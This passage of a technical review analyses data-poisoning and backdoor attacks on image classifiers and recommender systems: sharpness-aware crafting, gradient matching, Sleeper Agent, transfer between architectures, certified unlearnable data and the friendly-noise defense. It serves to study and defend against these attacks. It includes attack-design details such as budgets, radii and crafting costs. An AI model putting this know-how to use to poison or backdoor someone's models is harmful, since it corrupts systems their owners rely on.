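At 0.5 the poisons push almost entirely along $b$, the direction in which $Q$ curves most, and hardly along $a$, although $a$ is just as useful for lowering $Q$ at the surrogate. In a real network, the first-order estimate of the worst direction also gets less accurate with distance, and the network at the raised point may be unlike any that training would produce. The radius test can't distinguish these explanations, but success should eventually fall under either one.

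### Training length and computing cost

He and colleagues trained their victim models for 160 epochs, Xu and colleagues for 40, and Huang and colleagues for 200, cutting the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. Success rates from these papers therefore can't be compared directly. Comparing two attacks within one paper is safer, because both are tested with the same training recipe.

The main alternative to the sharpness step is to craft on several surrogates. Huang and colleagues used 24, which takes a lot of compute. Each poison requires 5,760 forward and backward passes (2 look-ahead steps × 2 to differentiate through them × 60 crafting steps × 24 surrogates). Crafting 500 poisons took about 6 GPU-hours, or 5 when the attacker loaded pretrained surrogates.

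Adding surrogates to gradient matching also takes more compute. With 250 crafting steps from each of eight random starts, the attacker takes 2,000 steps, and each step uses the gradients of every surrogate. Using four surrogates instead of one therefore takes about four times as much compute for crafting, plus the training of three more networks. With the extra surrogates, Geiping and colleagues raised the success rate on ResNet-18 victims by ten percentage points.

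The sharpness step adds almost no computation to crafting the poisoned data, so it can be worthwhile even if an ensemble works better. An attacker with enough computing power could use both.

### Stronger poisons or better transfer

A higher success rate on VGG11 could mean that the poisons became stronger on every victim, or that they lose less strength on an architecture the attacker didn't use. Only the second would support the idea that preparing for a neighborhood of models also prepares the attacker for quite different victims. The transfer ratio distinguishes the two because dividing by the success rate on the surrogate's own architecture cancels any gain that is proportional across architectures.

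In the architecture comparison of He and colleagues, targeted gradient matching has a transfer ratio of about 0.59 from ResNet-18 to VGG11, both with and without the sharpness step. The step strengthened the attack on both architectures by about the same proportion. By this measure, all of the gain on VGG11 comes from making better poisons for ResNet-18.

The equal ratios may even make the sharpness step look better than it is. For illustration, suppose the CIFAR-100 success rates above are the ResNet-18 results, and the rates on VGG11 victims are 59% as high.

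| Victim | Without the step | With the step | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.1% | 86.8% | 4.0 times |
| VGG11, ratio fixed at 0.59 | 36.6% | 51.2% | 1.8 times |
| VGG11, if the odds also rose fourfold | 36.6% | 69.8% | 4.0 times |

The ratio stayed at 0.59, so the step helps less on VGG11, the unfamiliar architecture. If it had improved the odds of success as much on VGG11 as on ResNet-18, the ratio would have risen to 0.80, because only the ResNet-18 result is approaching its ceiling. How much less it helps depends on the success rates, since odds and ratios behave almost alike when the rates are low.

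But the measurements are too coarse to exclude a small improvement in transfer. Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of targets with ResNet-18 victims and 47% with VGG11 victims, again with 50 targets. The ratio of the two rates is 0.59, with a standard error of roughly 0.1, and the difference between two such ratios has a standard error of about 0.14. The experiment could therefore easily miss a change from 0.59 to 0.7. An improvement as large as the gain on CIFAR-100 would probably have been visible.

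The ratio also varies far more between papers than it does with the sharpness step. Geiping and colleagues used the same method on the same pair of architectures and got a ratio of about 0.18. The two groups' budgets and training recipes may explain the difference. When Geiping and colleagues included VGG11 among the surrogates, success on VGG11 rose to 0.71 of the success on ResNet-18. Guessing the victim's architecture, or including it among several guesses, therefore helps an attacker much more than the sharpness step does. The sharpness step would be most valuable when the attacker can't guess the architecture, but the targeted results give the least evidence that it helps in that case.

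### Conflicting figures in the backdoor and availability results

The same calculation doesn't give a usable answer for backdoors, because He and colleagues report two different success rates for the original Sleeper Agent, without the sharpness step, on VGG11 victims. One table gives 85.8% and another gives 31.9% for the same stated budget. Chance can't plausibly explain the 54-point gap, since with 50 repeats the standard error of the difference is at most about 8 points. Either the experiments differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe, or one of the figures is wrong.

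The possible gain from the sharpness step depends on whether Sleeper Agent's baseline success rate on VGG11 is 85.8% or 31.9%. The transfer ratio, which is success on VGG11 divided by success on ResNet-18, is 2.7 times as large with the first figure as with the second. If 85.8% is right, the ratio is at least 0.86, since success on ResNet-18 can't exceed 100%, and the sharpness step can add at most 14 points on VGG11. If 31.9% is right, the step can add up to 68 points, and a sharpness-aware backdoor that worked on most VGG11 victims would be strong evidence of better transfer. A reader who takes the baseline from one table and the sharpness-aware result from the other could reach either conclusion. Until someone repeats the experiment, the backdoor results on VGG11 can't show whether the step improves transfer.

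The paper's main text and appendix also give different results for the error-maximizing availability attack. In this attack, the uphill step leads to a nearby model that the poisons already fool more easily, so the worst-case argument doesn't predict a gain. The reported gain is small, so the discrepancy makes it hard to trust. The discrepancy doesn't directly affect the targeted results.

### Tests by other researchers

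Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the SAPA gains. The closest work on image classifiers is *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* by Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), who wanted a test to detect badly trained or tampered models. They trained one ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-10 with SAPA's backdoor poisons. They altered 1% of the training images by up to 16/255 per pixel, used a radius of 0.05, and trained for 160 epochs.

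Tan and colleagues found that the ratio of the two models' accuracies on clean test pictures was 1.000 to three decimal places. This supports the claim that the poisoning is hard to notice from ordinary testing, at least for that pair of models. But they measured accuracy and sharpness, not how often the trigger worked, and they didn't train a model on ordinary Sleeper Agent poisons for comparison, so their experiment can't confirm that the sharpness step makes the backdoor more effective.

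Outside image classification, *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) applies sharpness-aware crafting to recommender systems, which choose the products or films a user sees. The attacker injects fake data so that the system recommends certain items more often. An ordinary attack crafted on a surrogate recommender called LightGCN worked exceptionally well on LightGCN victims. Against two other recommenders, WRMF and BPR, it worked less well than an attack crafted on a WRMF surrogate. When the attacker crafted the poison against an approximately worst-case model near the surrogate, the attack beat every baseline on three datasets and across different victims.

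These results show that sharpness-aware crafting can help beyond images and beyond one research group. They also come from direct tests on other kinds of victim models, where the image evidence is weakest. But an attack that does better on all victims, including those that match the surrogate, may simply be stronger. To show that transfer itself has improved, the attack would have to keep a larger share of its strength on other recommenders.

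### Differences between targets

Averages also don't show how unevenly targeted poisoning works. Xu and colleagues ran gradient matching against the first 100 test pictures of planes in CIFAR-10, trying each of the nine wrong labels for every picture. For each of the 900 combinations, they poisoned 1% of the training data and trained eight victim models from new random weights. The attacker knew the victims' architecture and training scheme, which is an easier setting for the attacker than SAPA assumes.

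The attacks succeeded 78.94% of the time on average. In 58.67% of the combinations, all eight victims gave the wrong label that the attacker wanted, while in 17.44%, fewer than 40% of them did. A better crafting method can't improve on the combinations that always work, so it could raise the overall average by at most 21 points. Any gain would have to come from the other 41% of combinations, where the attacks succeeded about half the time on average.

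SAPA could raise the average success rate by making attacks that worked half the time work nearly always, while doing nothing for the hardest targets. It could also make attacks work on some of those hard targets. The average doesn't show which happened, and the difference matters to someone who wants a particular picture misclassified.

Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks for 40 epochs each to find the hard targets without running an attack. For each test picture, they measured the share of correct classifications across all epochs and runs, which they call ergodic prediction accuracy. A picture whose predicted label keeps changing during clean training should lie close to a boundary between classes, so a small effect from the poisons should be enough to get it misclassified. They then attacked the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring pictures of each class, 72,000 attacks in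 all. Among planes, the success rate was 47.28% for the high scorers and 93.83% for the low scorers.

The extremes differ a lot, but the score is a weak predictor for ordinary pictures. In a random sample of 200 planes, its correlation with gradient matching's success was only −0.144, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The score also failed to identify hard targets consistently on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training pictures each. Xu and colleagues think the networks there were underfitted, which made their predictions during training too noisy. Clean models also misclassify some of the low-scoring CIFAR-10 pictures. In 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of picture and wrong label, the clean model already predicted the attacker's intended label, and the researchers removed those combinations before comparing labels.

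The choice of wrong label made a large difference even for the same pictures. For pictures of birds, average success rates ranged from 60% for the hardest label to induce to 84% for the easiest. For ships, they ranged from 67% to 93%. These gaps are about as large as SAPA's 24.7-point gain on CIFAR-100, although picking the highest and lowest of nine labels after the fact exaggerates them somewhat. A fair test of a new crafting method therefore has to use the same targets and wrong labels as the attack it is compared with.

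Xu and colleagues also propose a measure that depends on the wrong label, and it is closely related to SAPA's uphill step. Starting from a clean model with weights $\theta_c$, they take the gradient of the attacker's loss for one target picture and move the weights downhill along it in a single step. The poisoning distance is the smallest step size that makes the model give the wrong label:

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0 : f(x;\theta_c-\eta\,\nabla Q(\theta_c))=y^{\text{adv}}\}.$$

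Targeted SAPA uses the same gradient at a clean model but moves the weights uphill by a fixed distance, to a network that is harder to fool. That distance isn't comparable to $\delta$, which multiplies the gradient and so moves the weights by $\delta\|\nabla Q(\theta_c)\|$. In eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the average $\delta$ was larger for the hardest wrong label than for the easiest. The differences were usually much smaller than the spread between individual images, so $\delta$ is better at ranking groups than at predicting the outcome of a single attack.

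The researchers repeated the comparison on VGG-13, which is slightly deeper than VGG11. With "bird" as the wrong label, gradient matching succeeded on 21.9% of the consistently classified pictures, 78.1% of the middle group and 100% of the least consistent. They didn't test SAPA, so we can't tell from their results whether the sharpness step helps with the hard targets or mainly with those where gradient matching already works some of the time.

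## Whether a small neighborhood can stand for unseen victims

He and colleagues don't prove that preparing for the worst weights within 0.05 of the surrogate also prepares an attacker for a victim that started from different random weights. The closest thing to a proof is in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, a paper on recommender systems in which Xie and colleagues bound the attacker's loss on an unseen victim. The algebra is sound, but the bound requires the victim's weights to end up extremely close to the surrogate's.

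### A bound on the attacker's loss

A recommender system learns from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and a 1 wherever a user liked the item. The attacker can't change real users' rows but can register fake accounts and choose what they like. From the table the system learns an embedding, a short list of numbers, for every user and every item. An item's score for a user is the inner product of their embeddings, and the system recommends the items with the highest scores. If $s_{ui}$ is the score of item $i$ for user $u$, and the attacker wants to promote the items in a set $T$, the attacker's loss is

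$$Q(\theta)=-\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{u}\log\frac{e^{s_{ut}}}{\sum_i e^{s_{ui}}}.$$

It is low when real users' scores for the promoted items are high compared with their scores for everything else.

The attack, called SharpAP, works in rounds. In each round the attacker trains a surrogate on the real and fake rows together, takes the uphill step from the trained weights, and works out which changes to the fake rows would lower $Q$ at the raised point. Those changes are fractional, so the attacker then gives each fake user the items with the highest values, up to a fixed number, and drops the rest. The surrogate has already learned from the poison when the attacker computes the step, so SharpAP follows the sharpness-aware objective more closely than targeted SAPA does. (The step as Xie and colleagues print it multiplies by the gradient's length instead of dividing by it. If their code does the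 same, the step isn't as long as they state.)

Their justification begins with the average of $Q$ over all victims that fit the poisoned data. This average can't exceed the value of $Q$ on the worst of them, so an attacker who lowers the worst case lowers an upper bound on the average. But the average itself can still rise. In the one-weight example, poison B had the lower worst case and the higher average.

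They then replace the worst victim with the worst point near the surrogate. Let $\theta^*$ be the surrogate's trained weights, $\theta_v$ the victim's, and $d=\theta_v-\theta^*$. Suppose that $\|d\|\le\rho$ and that $Q$ is $\beta$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(\theta_v)&\le Q(\theta^*)+\langle\nabla Q(\theta^*),d\rangle+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|d\|^2 &&\text{(smoothness)}\\
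&\le Q(\theta^*)+\|\nabla Q(\theta^*)\|\,\|d\|+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|d\|^2 &&\text{(Cauchy–Schwarz)}\\
&\le Q(\theta^*)+\rho\,\|\nabla Q(\theta^*)\|+\tfrac{\beta\rho^2}{2} &&\text{(since }\|d\|\le\rho).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two terms of the last line are the straight-line estimate of the worst loss within the radius, and the attacker minimizes roughly this estimate. The bound can be tight. In the one-weight example, poison A has $\beta=40$, so at a radius of 0.1 the bound is $0.10+0.20+0.20=0.50$, which equals its true worst-case loss.

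Smoothness is a fairly mild condition here, since it only has to hold between $\theta^*$ and $\theta_v$, for some finite $\beta$. The proof depends mainly on the assumption that $\|d\|\le\rho$. Xie and colleagues defend it by noting that recommenders trained on the same table place users and items in a common embedding space, so their solutions shouldn't be arbitrarily far apart, but they don't measure any distances.

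The assumption is doubtful even for two copies of the same recommender, because multiplying every embedding by −1 moves the weights by twice their own length without changing any score, and so without changing $L$ or $Q$. Rotating all the embeddings together also leaves the scores unchanged, and the random starting weights largely decide which rotation a run ends up with. One could repair the assumption by requiring only that some rotated copy of the victim lie within $\rho$ of the surrogate, but the radius is 0.05 for the whole table of embeddings. The film dataset in the main experiments has 9,246 users and items, so each embedding can move by only about 0.0005 if the movement is spread evenly. By comparison, a score of 0.5 requires at least one of the two embeddings to be longer than 0.7.

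Different kinds of recommenders raise a further problem. LightGCN, one of the victims in the experiments, mixes each embedding with those of its neighbors in the table before taking inner products. The same weights therefore give different scores in LightGCN than in a plain model, so $Q$ is a different function of the weights. Comparing the mixed embeddings would avoid this problem. But $\theta_v-\theta^*$ has no meaning for image classifiers with different architectures, so the bound can't explain a gain on another image architecture.

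### How far apart trained networks are

For two networks of the same architecture the distance does exist, and there is a published measurement to set against 0.05. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, trained ten ResNet-18s on the same poisoned version of CIFAR-10, varying the initial weights, the order of the data and the augmentation. They then compared the networks weight by weight. The differences averaged almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01. That looks small until one counts the weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million, so the distance between two of these networks is roughly

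$$0.01\times\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}\approx 33,$$

or about 660 times SAPA's radius. For two networks to lie within 0.05 of each other, their weights could differ by only about 0.000015 each.

At a distance of 33 the bound is useless, because its last term becomes about $550\beta$. Even with a $\beta$ as small as 0.01, that term is about 5.5. A network that guesses among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3 on a single picture, so the bound allows the attack to do worse on the victim than guessing would. For comparison, at the learning rate of 0.1 that Wang and colleagues use, one plain gradient step covers a distance of 0.05 when the gradient has length 0.5.

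The figure of 33 overstates the gap in one respect. The ten networks presumably learned similar hidden units in different orders, which adds to the distance without affecting predictions. Matching the units before measuring would bring the networks closer, but the assumption would hold only if matching removed more than 99.8% of the distance.

Comparing predictions instead of weights avoids the problem. Fort and colleagues took three independently trained small networks and made many variants of each by moving the weights in random directions, switching units off at random, or adding one of two kinds of Gaussian noise fitted to the last stretch of training. Some variants ended up far from the original weights but still made much the same predictions as the run they came from, and their predictions didn't overlap with those of the other runs. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on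 pictures of house numbers, which they had never seen, disagreement on the study's scale was 0.384 among independent runs and 0.155 among variants made with random moves. The gap widened with harder datasets and more powerful networks. Random variants can't rule out that some special direction leads quickly to a network like the other runs, but none of the four methods found one.

Taking a longer step from the surrogate wouldn't solve this. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes high-loss barriers between the basins that networks trained from different seeds reach. A straight line from the surrogate to another solution therefore passes through weights where no training run would stop. To cover several basins, the attacker has to train several surrogates. According to the survey, people who average networks to improve predictions commonly train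 five and gain less from each additional one, but this doesn't establish whether five would be enough for an attacker.

When Fort and colleagues varied the initial weights and the data order separately, both affected the network's predictions, but the initial weights had the larger effect. Even with both fixed, repeated runs on a graphics processor gave slightly different predictions. On Google's TPU chips, identical settings always produced the same network.

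### A weaker claim, and the recommender experiments

The uphill step can be useful even if victims lie more than 0.05 from the surrogate. It may keep the poisons from fitting peculiarities of one surrogate, as SAM keeps a model from fitting peculiarities of its training set. No bound supports this looser claim, but it implies that the step should help more on victims that differ from the surrogate than on victims of the same kind.

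SAPA's results on images don't show that, since its transfer ratio to VGG11 was the same with and without the step. SharpAP's results look different. For their main test, Xie and colleagues used MovieLens-1M, which has 6,014 users and 3,232 films after processing. To promote five randomly chosen films, they added 1% fake users, about 60, each liking at most 38 films, the average for real users. The hit rate is the share of real users with at least one of the five films in their top 20 recommendations. The surrogate was WRMF, a simple model that factors the table into embeddings, and the base attack was RevAdv, an existing method. The researchers averaged ten runs, each with new target films, starting profiles for the fake users and training seeds.

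| Victim | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with the step | Change due to the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (same as surrogate) | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% | +5% |
| BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% | +30% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% | +31% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% | +17% |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 2.03% | 2.34% | +15% |

BPR uses the same kind of embeddings as WRMF but learns to rank a user's liked items above the others. SGL and SimGCL add a training objective to graph models like LightGCN. On LightGCN, the ordinary attack reaches about 45 more users than no attack, and the sharpness-aware attack reaches about 135 more.

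The last column compares the two attacks, whereas Xie and colleagues report gains over an unattacked system, 48% on BPR and 27% on WRMF, which include what RevAdv achieves alone. Hit rates also include users who would have seen one of the films anyway. Without those users, the attack's own effect grows by about 30% on WRMF and more than triples on BPR, from 0.39 to 1.40 points. This sharpens the contrast between models of the surrogate's kind and the others, but the small starting figures are uncertain because the unattacked hit rate on BPR varies by 0.3 points.

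The table doesn't label the spread around each average as a standard deviation or a standard error. If it is a standard deviation, all five gains are much larger than chance would explain. If it is a standard error, the gains on BPR, LightGCN and SimGCL can still be distinguished from chance, but those on WRMF and SGL can't.

The results so far fit the overfitting account. The pattern also holds for four other base attacks on MovieLens, with gains of 4–6% on WRMF and 7–37% on the other victims, and for RevAdv on two larger datasets, Gowalla and Amazon-book. But with the DADA attack on Gowalla, the gain on WRMF is about as large as on any other victim. And when the attacker promotes popular films to women but not to men, the step adds 30% on WRMF and 26% on LightGCN.

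A better test is to change the surrogate. If WRMF gains little because it matches the surrogate, it should gain more once the attacker crafts on something else, and the new surrogate's kind should gain less. Xie and colleagues repeated the MovieLens experiment with LightGCN as the surrogate. Averaging the relative gains over the four base attacks other than RevAdv gives:

| Victim | Gain with WRMF surrogate | Gain with LightGCN surrogate |
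|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 5% | 6% |
| BPR | 33% | 29% |
| LightGCN | 25% | 15% |
| SGL | 12% | 20% |
| SimGCL | 11% | 10% |

LightGCN gains less when it is also the surrogate, as predicted. Contrary to the prediction, WRMF gains about 5% whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so most of the contrast in the first table probably comes from WRMF itself and not from whether it matches the surrogate. BPR gains a lot with either surrogate. The researchers suggest that BPR's ranking objective gives it sharper minima and makes it more sensitive to small changes in the data, but they didn't measure this.

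That table omits RevAdv because some of its reported results are probably a copying error. With the step added, its results on WRMF and BPR are identical for the two surrogates to four decimal places on two different measures, which two separately crafted sets of fake users would hardly produce. The unattacked hit rate on SimGCL also changes from 1.52% to 2.42% between the two experiments, although it can't depend on the surrogate. The other rows may be fine, but someone should rerun the comparison before relying on it.

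The effect of the radius is stronger evidence. Xie and colleagues tried radii of 0.005, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. At small radii the attack turns back into its base attack, and at large radii it gets worse, which they attribute to the raised model drifting away from what the recommender's training would produce. SAPA's success also peaked, near 0.1, which is about one three-hundredth of the distance between two trained ResNet-18s. This fits a mild guard against overfitting much better than a neighborhood that contains actual victims, because in that case the benefit should keep growing until the neighborhood is large enough to contain some.

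The researchers plot $Q$ on a 20-by-20 grid of weights around the surrogate as evidence that SharpAP flattens it. The surface is smoother than with the base attack, but the grid is far too coarse to show the neighborhood they optimize over. They multiply two random directions, each with standard normal entries, by values between −10 and 10. With at least 9,246 weights, the grid points closest to the surrogate are at least 70 away from it, or 1,400 times the neighborhood's radius. The plot may show that $Q$ is smoother at long range, but the bound doesn't cover that range.

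The poisons also remained effective against three defenses, though all three lowered the hit rates. One defense removes suspected fake users, and the other two train the recommender to resist manipulation. In five of six comparisons, the sharpness-aware attack under the strongest defense still did better than its base attack with no defense. However, how well an attack survives defenses is separate from how well it transfers, and a stronger attack would tend to do better at both.

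### Guarantees over a region of weights

Sharpness-aware crafting lowers $Q$ at one approximately worst point, with no promise about the rest of the neighborhood. Wang and colleagues try to give such a promise for availability attacks that people use to protect their own pictures. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a surrogate on the poisoned data, adding random noise to its weights during training so that it learns to tolerate noise.
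2. Make 1,000 noisy copies by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, and measure each copy's accuracy on clean pictures.
3. Read off a high quantile of the 1,000 accuracies.

The guarantee concerns what happens when the center of the noise moves. Take any shift $v$ of length at most $\eta$, and draw networks with the same noise around $\hat\theta+v$, where $\hat\theta$ are the surrogate's weights. At least a share $q$ of those networks will have a clean accuracy no higher than the certified value. To allow for the shift, the certifier has to use a stricter quantile than $q$ in step 3, namely

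$$\bar q=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $q=0.9$, $\sigma=0.8$ and $\eta=1$, $\bar q$ is 0.994, so the certified value is close to the highest accuracy among the 1,000 copies. (The method also adds a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence.) Much larger shifts would need more copies than that, since 1,000 can certify only up to about $1.3\sigma$.

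The certified values look impressive. For CIFAR-10, with poisons crafted to lower these values, 90% of the networks drawn around any center up to 1.0 away have a clean accuracy of at most 13.7%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. For CIFAR-100, the value is 1.5%, and guessing gives 1%.

But the guarantee applies to randomly drawn networks, which training does not produce. The distances show how different trained networks are from these draws.

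| Weights | Distance from the starting network | Multiple of SAPA's radius |
|---|---|---|
| Point reached by the uphill step | 0.05 | 1 |
| Poisoned network after a short repair on clean pictures | up to 1 | up to 20 |
| Another ResNet-18 trained from new random weights | about 33 | about 660 |
| Typical noisy copy, $\sigma=0.25$ | about 830 | about 17,000 |
| Typical noisy copy, $\sigma=0.8$ | about 2,650 | about 53,000 |

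Wang and colleagues argue that their region covers retrained networks, because retrained weights differ by about 0.01 while the noise easily reaches 0.5 in each weight. This is right for each weight separately, but not for all 11 million weights together. A difference of 0.01 per weight gives a total distance of about 33, while nearly all the noisy copies lie about 830 from the center, and the chance that one falls as close as 33 is effectively zero. A statement about 90% of the copies therefore may not hold for the trained networks, which could behave quite differently. Wang and colleagues also compared the weights of their ten networks only with each other. Those networks may be farther from the noise-trained surrogate at the center of the certified region.

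Their repair experiments show that the choice of network matters. They trained a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way on poisoned CIFAR-10, and it reached 11.6% accuracy on clean images. They then fine-tuned it on 20% of the clean training set while keeping the weights within a set distance of their starting values. Accuracy rose to 72%, with most of the recovery within a distance of 1, so a working classifier exists very near the poisoned one. The same procedure barely helped the noise-trained surrogate, whose accuracy rose from 10.7% to 13.0%. The certificate holds around that surrogate, but a victim would have the ordinary network.

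An owner with no clean data can't carry out this repair, so it isn't a prediction about real victims. But it shows why an availability attacker can't simply enlarge the neighborhood and require the attack to work on every model in it. The attack fails on some model within a distance of 1, much as there is always a model that fits the poisoned data and still classifies the parrot correctly.

The poisons behind these certificates are also made using a different kind of neighborhood. SAPA's attacker moves the weights to one approximately worst point, while Wang and colleagues lower the average loss over random noise in the weights. With noise of 0.25 per weight, the weights typically move about five times SAPA's radius along any single direction, including the uphill one. Wang and colleagues object that SAPA's shift depends on the particular model and data, and may not carry over when the victim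 trains with a different loss.

Their evidence that random noise gives better poisons is mixed. On ordinarily trained ResNet-18 victims, the new poisons and the standard error-minimizing ones both bring CIFAR-10 accuracy down to about 12%, which leaves no room for a difference. The new ones are harder to repair, since fine-tuning on clean data restores accuracy to 72% against 79% for the standard poisons on CIFAR-10, and to 32% against 43% on CIFAR-100. A third method uses no surrogate and changes one well-chosen pixel for each class. When each set of CIFAR-10 poisons was certified around a surrogate trained separately on it, with $\sigma=0.8$ and a shift of 1, the values were 13.4% for the new poisons, 13.7% for the single pixel and 14.3% for the standard ones. The single-pixel poison doesn't depend on any model, so it avoids the problem of unseen victims, and by this measure it does almost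 as well as the new poisons.

All the image experiments use one noise pattern per class, because surrogates trained on separate patterns for each picture didn't converge well. The only test on text used SST-2, a set of sentences labelled as positive or negative, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time. Wang and colleagues took poisons made by an existing method and certified an accuracy of 61% at a shift of 1. The surrogate itself scored 52%, and guessing gives about 50%. This test checks the certificate on a small model, doesn't involve sharpness-aware crafting, and gives little idea of what would happen with a large language model.

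## The sharp regions that poisons leave in the training loss

Sharpness-aware crafting shapes the attacker's loss $Q$, which the victim model's owner never computes. Poisons also change the training loss $L$, which the owner can measure. Some researchers hold the weights fixed, change the pixels of a poisoned image and record how its loss responds. Others change the weights, as in the definition of sharpness, and record the average loss over many images, usually clean ones. A poisoning attack can have a large effect on one of these measures and almost none on the other.

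### Sharp spots around the effective poisons

In gradient matching, a correctly labelled photograph of a dog has to push the weights the way a mislabelled parrot would. Write $g(x)$ for the gradient that picture $x$ contributes to a training step. For a small pixel change $\delta$,

$$g(x+\delta)\approx g(x)+J\delta,$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the gradient with respect to the pixels. If $J$ is small around a photograph, no change of 16 pixel steps or less turns the gradient far enough. The attacker therefore needs photographs near which the gradient changes quickly.

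Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, plotted the loss around poisoned pictures. They varied one picture's pixels along two random directions and found a small region of high training loss at the point the attacker had chosen. Around all the poisoned pictures together, the victim model's loss formed a sharp peak, and its predictions varied a lot at random points close to those pictures.

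Most poisons don't leave sharp regions in the training loss. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) tested different combinations of 500 gradient-matching poisons to find the smallest set that made the attack work on a model trained from scratch. That set contained 40 images, about 8% of the poisons. Yang et al. explain that the loss is fairly smooth around the other images, so the attacker could only partly align their gradients with the one the attack needed.

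An effective poison has a higher loss than slightly different versions of the same picture, but not the highest loss in the training set, so an owner can't find the poisons by sorting the dataset by loss. When Yang and colleagues dropped the highest-loss pictures during training, they removed mostly clean ones. Dropping pictures whose gradients were unlike any others in their class worked much better. It cut the success of gradient matching from 45% to 1%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.95% to 90.26%.

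The evidence that these sharp regions exist is mainly a set of plots from one research group. Liu and colleagues do not report how much sharper the loss is at poisons than at clean images, which would be the natural next thing to measure.

### Why a small change disarms a poison

The attacker can change the gradient's direction because the gradient is sensitive to changes in the picture, and the owner can use the same sensitivity to undo that change. If the owner adds noise $\mu$ to a poisoned picture, its gradient moves by roughly $J\mu$, and $J$ is large at an effective poison.

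That can't be the whole explanation for random noise, though. Random noise averages to zero, so if the linear formula held exactly, fresh noise at every training step would cancel out over a long run. The noise has a lasting effect only because the gradient doesn't change linearly with the pixels. An owner who adds fresh noise at each step is, on average, minimizing

$$\bar\ell(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\,\ell\big(f(x+\mu;\theta),y\big),$$

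the loss averaged over a cloud of slightly different pictures. Narrow peaks mostly vanish from this average. Suppose that along one pixel direction the loss has a bell-shaped peak with height 2 and a width of 2 pixel steps (one standard deviation). Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 16 reduces its height to

$$2\times\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2+16^2}}\approx0.25.$$

Averaging would leave a peak 100 steps wide with about 99% of its height. It preserves features that depend on large pixel changes but is likely to remove an effect that depends on an exact pattern of small changes.

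### The friendly-noise defense

The owner doesn't know which pictures carry poison, so Liu and colleagues change all of them. Their defense has three steps:

1. Train for five epochs with only random noise added to the pictures.
2. Using this partly trained model, find a fixed change $\epsilon_i$ for each picture that is as large as possible, up to 16 pixel steps, without altering the model's prediction much.
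3. For the rest of training, add $\epsilon_i$ and fresh random noise to every picture at each step, and keep the original labels.

The fixed change is the friendly noise. It solves

$$\epsilon_i=\arg\min_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le 16}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x_i+\epsilon)\,\|\,f(x_i)\big)-\lambda\|\epsilon\|_2,$$

where the first term measures how much the predicted probabilities shift and the second rewards larger noise. The five-epoch start is a compromise. Before then the model hasn't learned which parts of a picture matter, and much later the poisons have already taken effect.

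The main results use random noise that moves each pixel up or down by 16 steps. The attackers poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. Sleeper Agent is a backdoor attack, and the others are targeted. Bullseye Polytope and Poison Frogs are attacks on an owner who retrains only the last layer of a pretrained network.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
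| Gradient matching, 8 pixel steps | 50% | 0% | 93.55% | 91.55% |
| Gradient matching, 16 pixel steps | 75% | 0% | 93.50% | 91.52% |
| MetaPoison, 8 pixel steps | 45% | 20% | 87.61% | 90.82% |
| Sleeper Agent | 91.72% | 31.20% | 93.36% | 91.31% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100% | 35% | 92.13% | 79.35% |
| Poison Frogs | 100% | 30% | 92.12% | 79.07% |

The defense is strongest against gradient matching. None of the 20 poisoned datasets in the 16-step test succeeded, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The MetaPoison comparison is confounded because the undefended victims trained without augmentation and the defended ones trained with it. That difference explains the rise in accuracy and probably some of the fall in attack success, since augmentation alone weakens many poisons. The defense lowers accuracy by about two points for models trained from scratch, but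 by 13 points when the owner retrains only the last layer.

Another test tried the two kinds of noise separately. With friendly noise alone, limited to 32 pixel steps, gradient matching succeeded 10% of the time and the model's accuracy was 91.73%. Uniform random noise alone, of up to 32 steps, reduced success to 0% with 91.61% accuracy, about as good as the combined defense. Adding friendly noise helped more when the random noise was harsher. With Gaussian noise or noise that moved every pixel by the full amount, random noise alone lowered accuracy by four points, and the combination lowered it by two.

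Much of the protection therefore comes from adding random noise to the pictures, which is what one would expect if effective poisons sat on narrow peaks in the loss. But the experiment doesn't prove that the peaks cause the attack to succeed, because the noise both flattens the plotted loss and disrupts the matched gradients, and nobody has changed one without the other.

An attacker who knows about the defense can include noise while crafting poisons. When Liu and colleagues tried this with Sleeper Agent, it succeeded against defended victims about 31% of the time, compared with 21.5% for the ordinary attack. They conclude that the adaptive attacks fail, but the margins of error are 8 to 9 points on each figure, so a modest gain is still possible. They didn't test SAPA. Its targeted version changes only the direction that the poisons have to match, so its poisons should depend on the same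 kind of sharp region and be about as easy to neutralize.

### A backdoor that leaves the pixels' loss flat

Sharp regions may appear only when attackers keep the correct labels, because an attacker who can also change labels doesn't have to make an ordinary image produce an unusual gradient.

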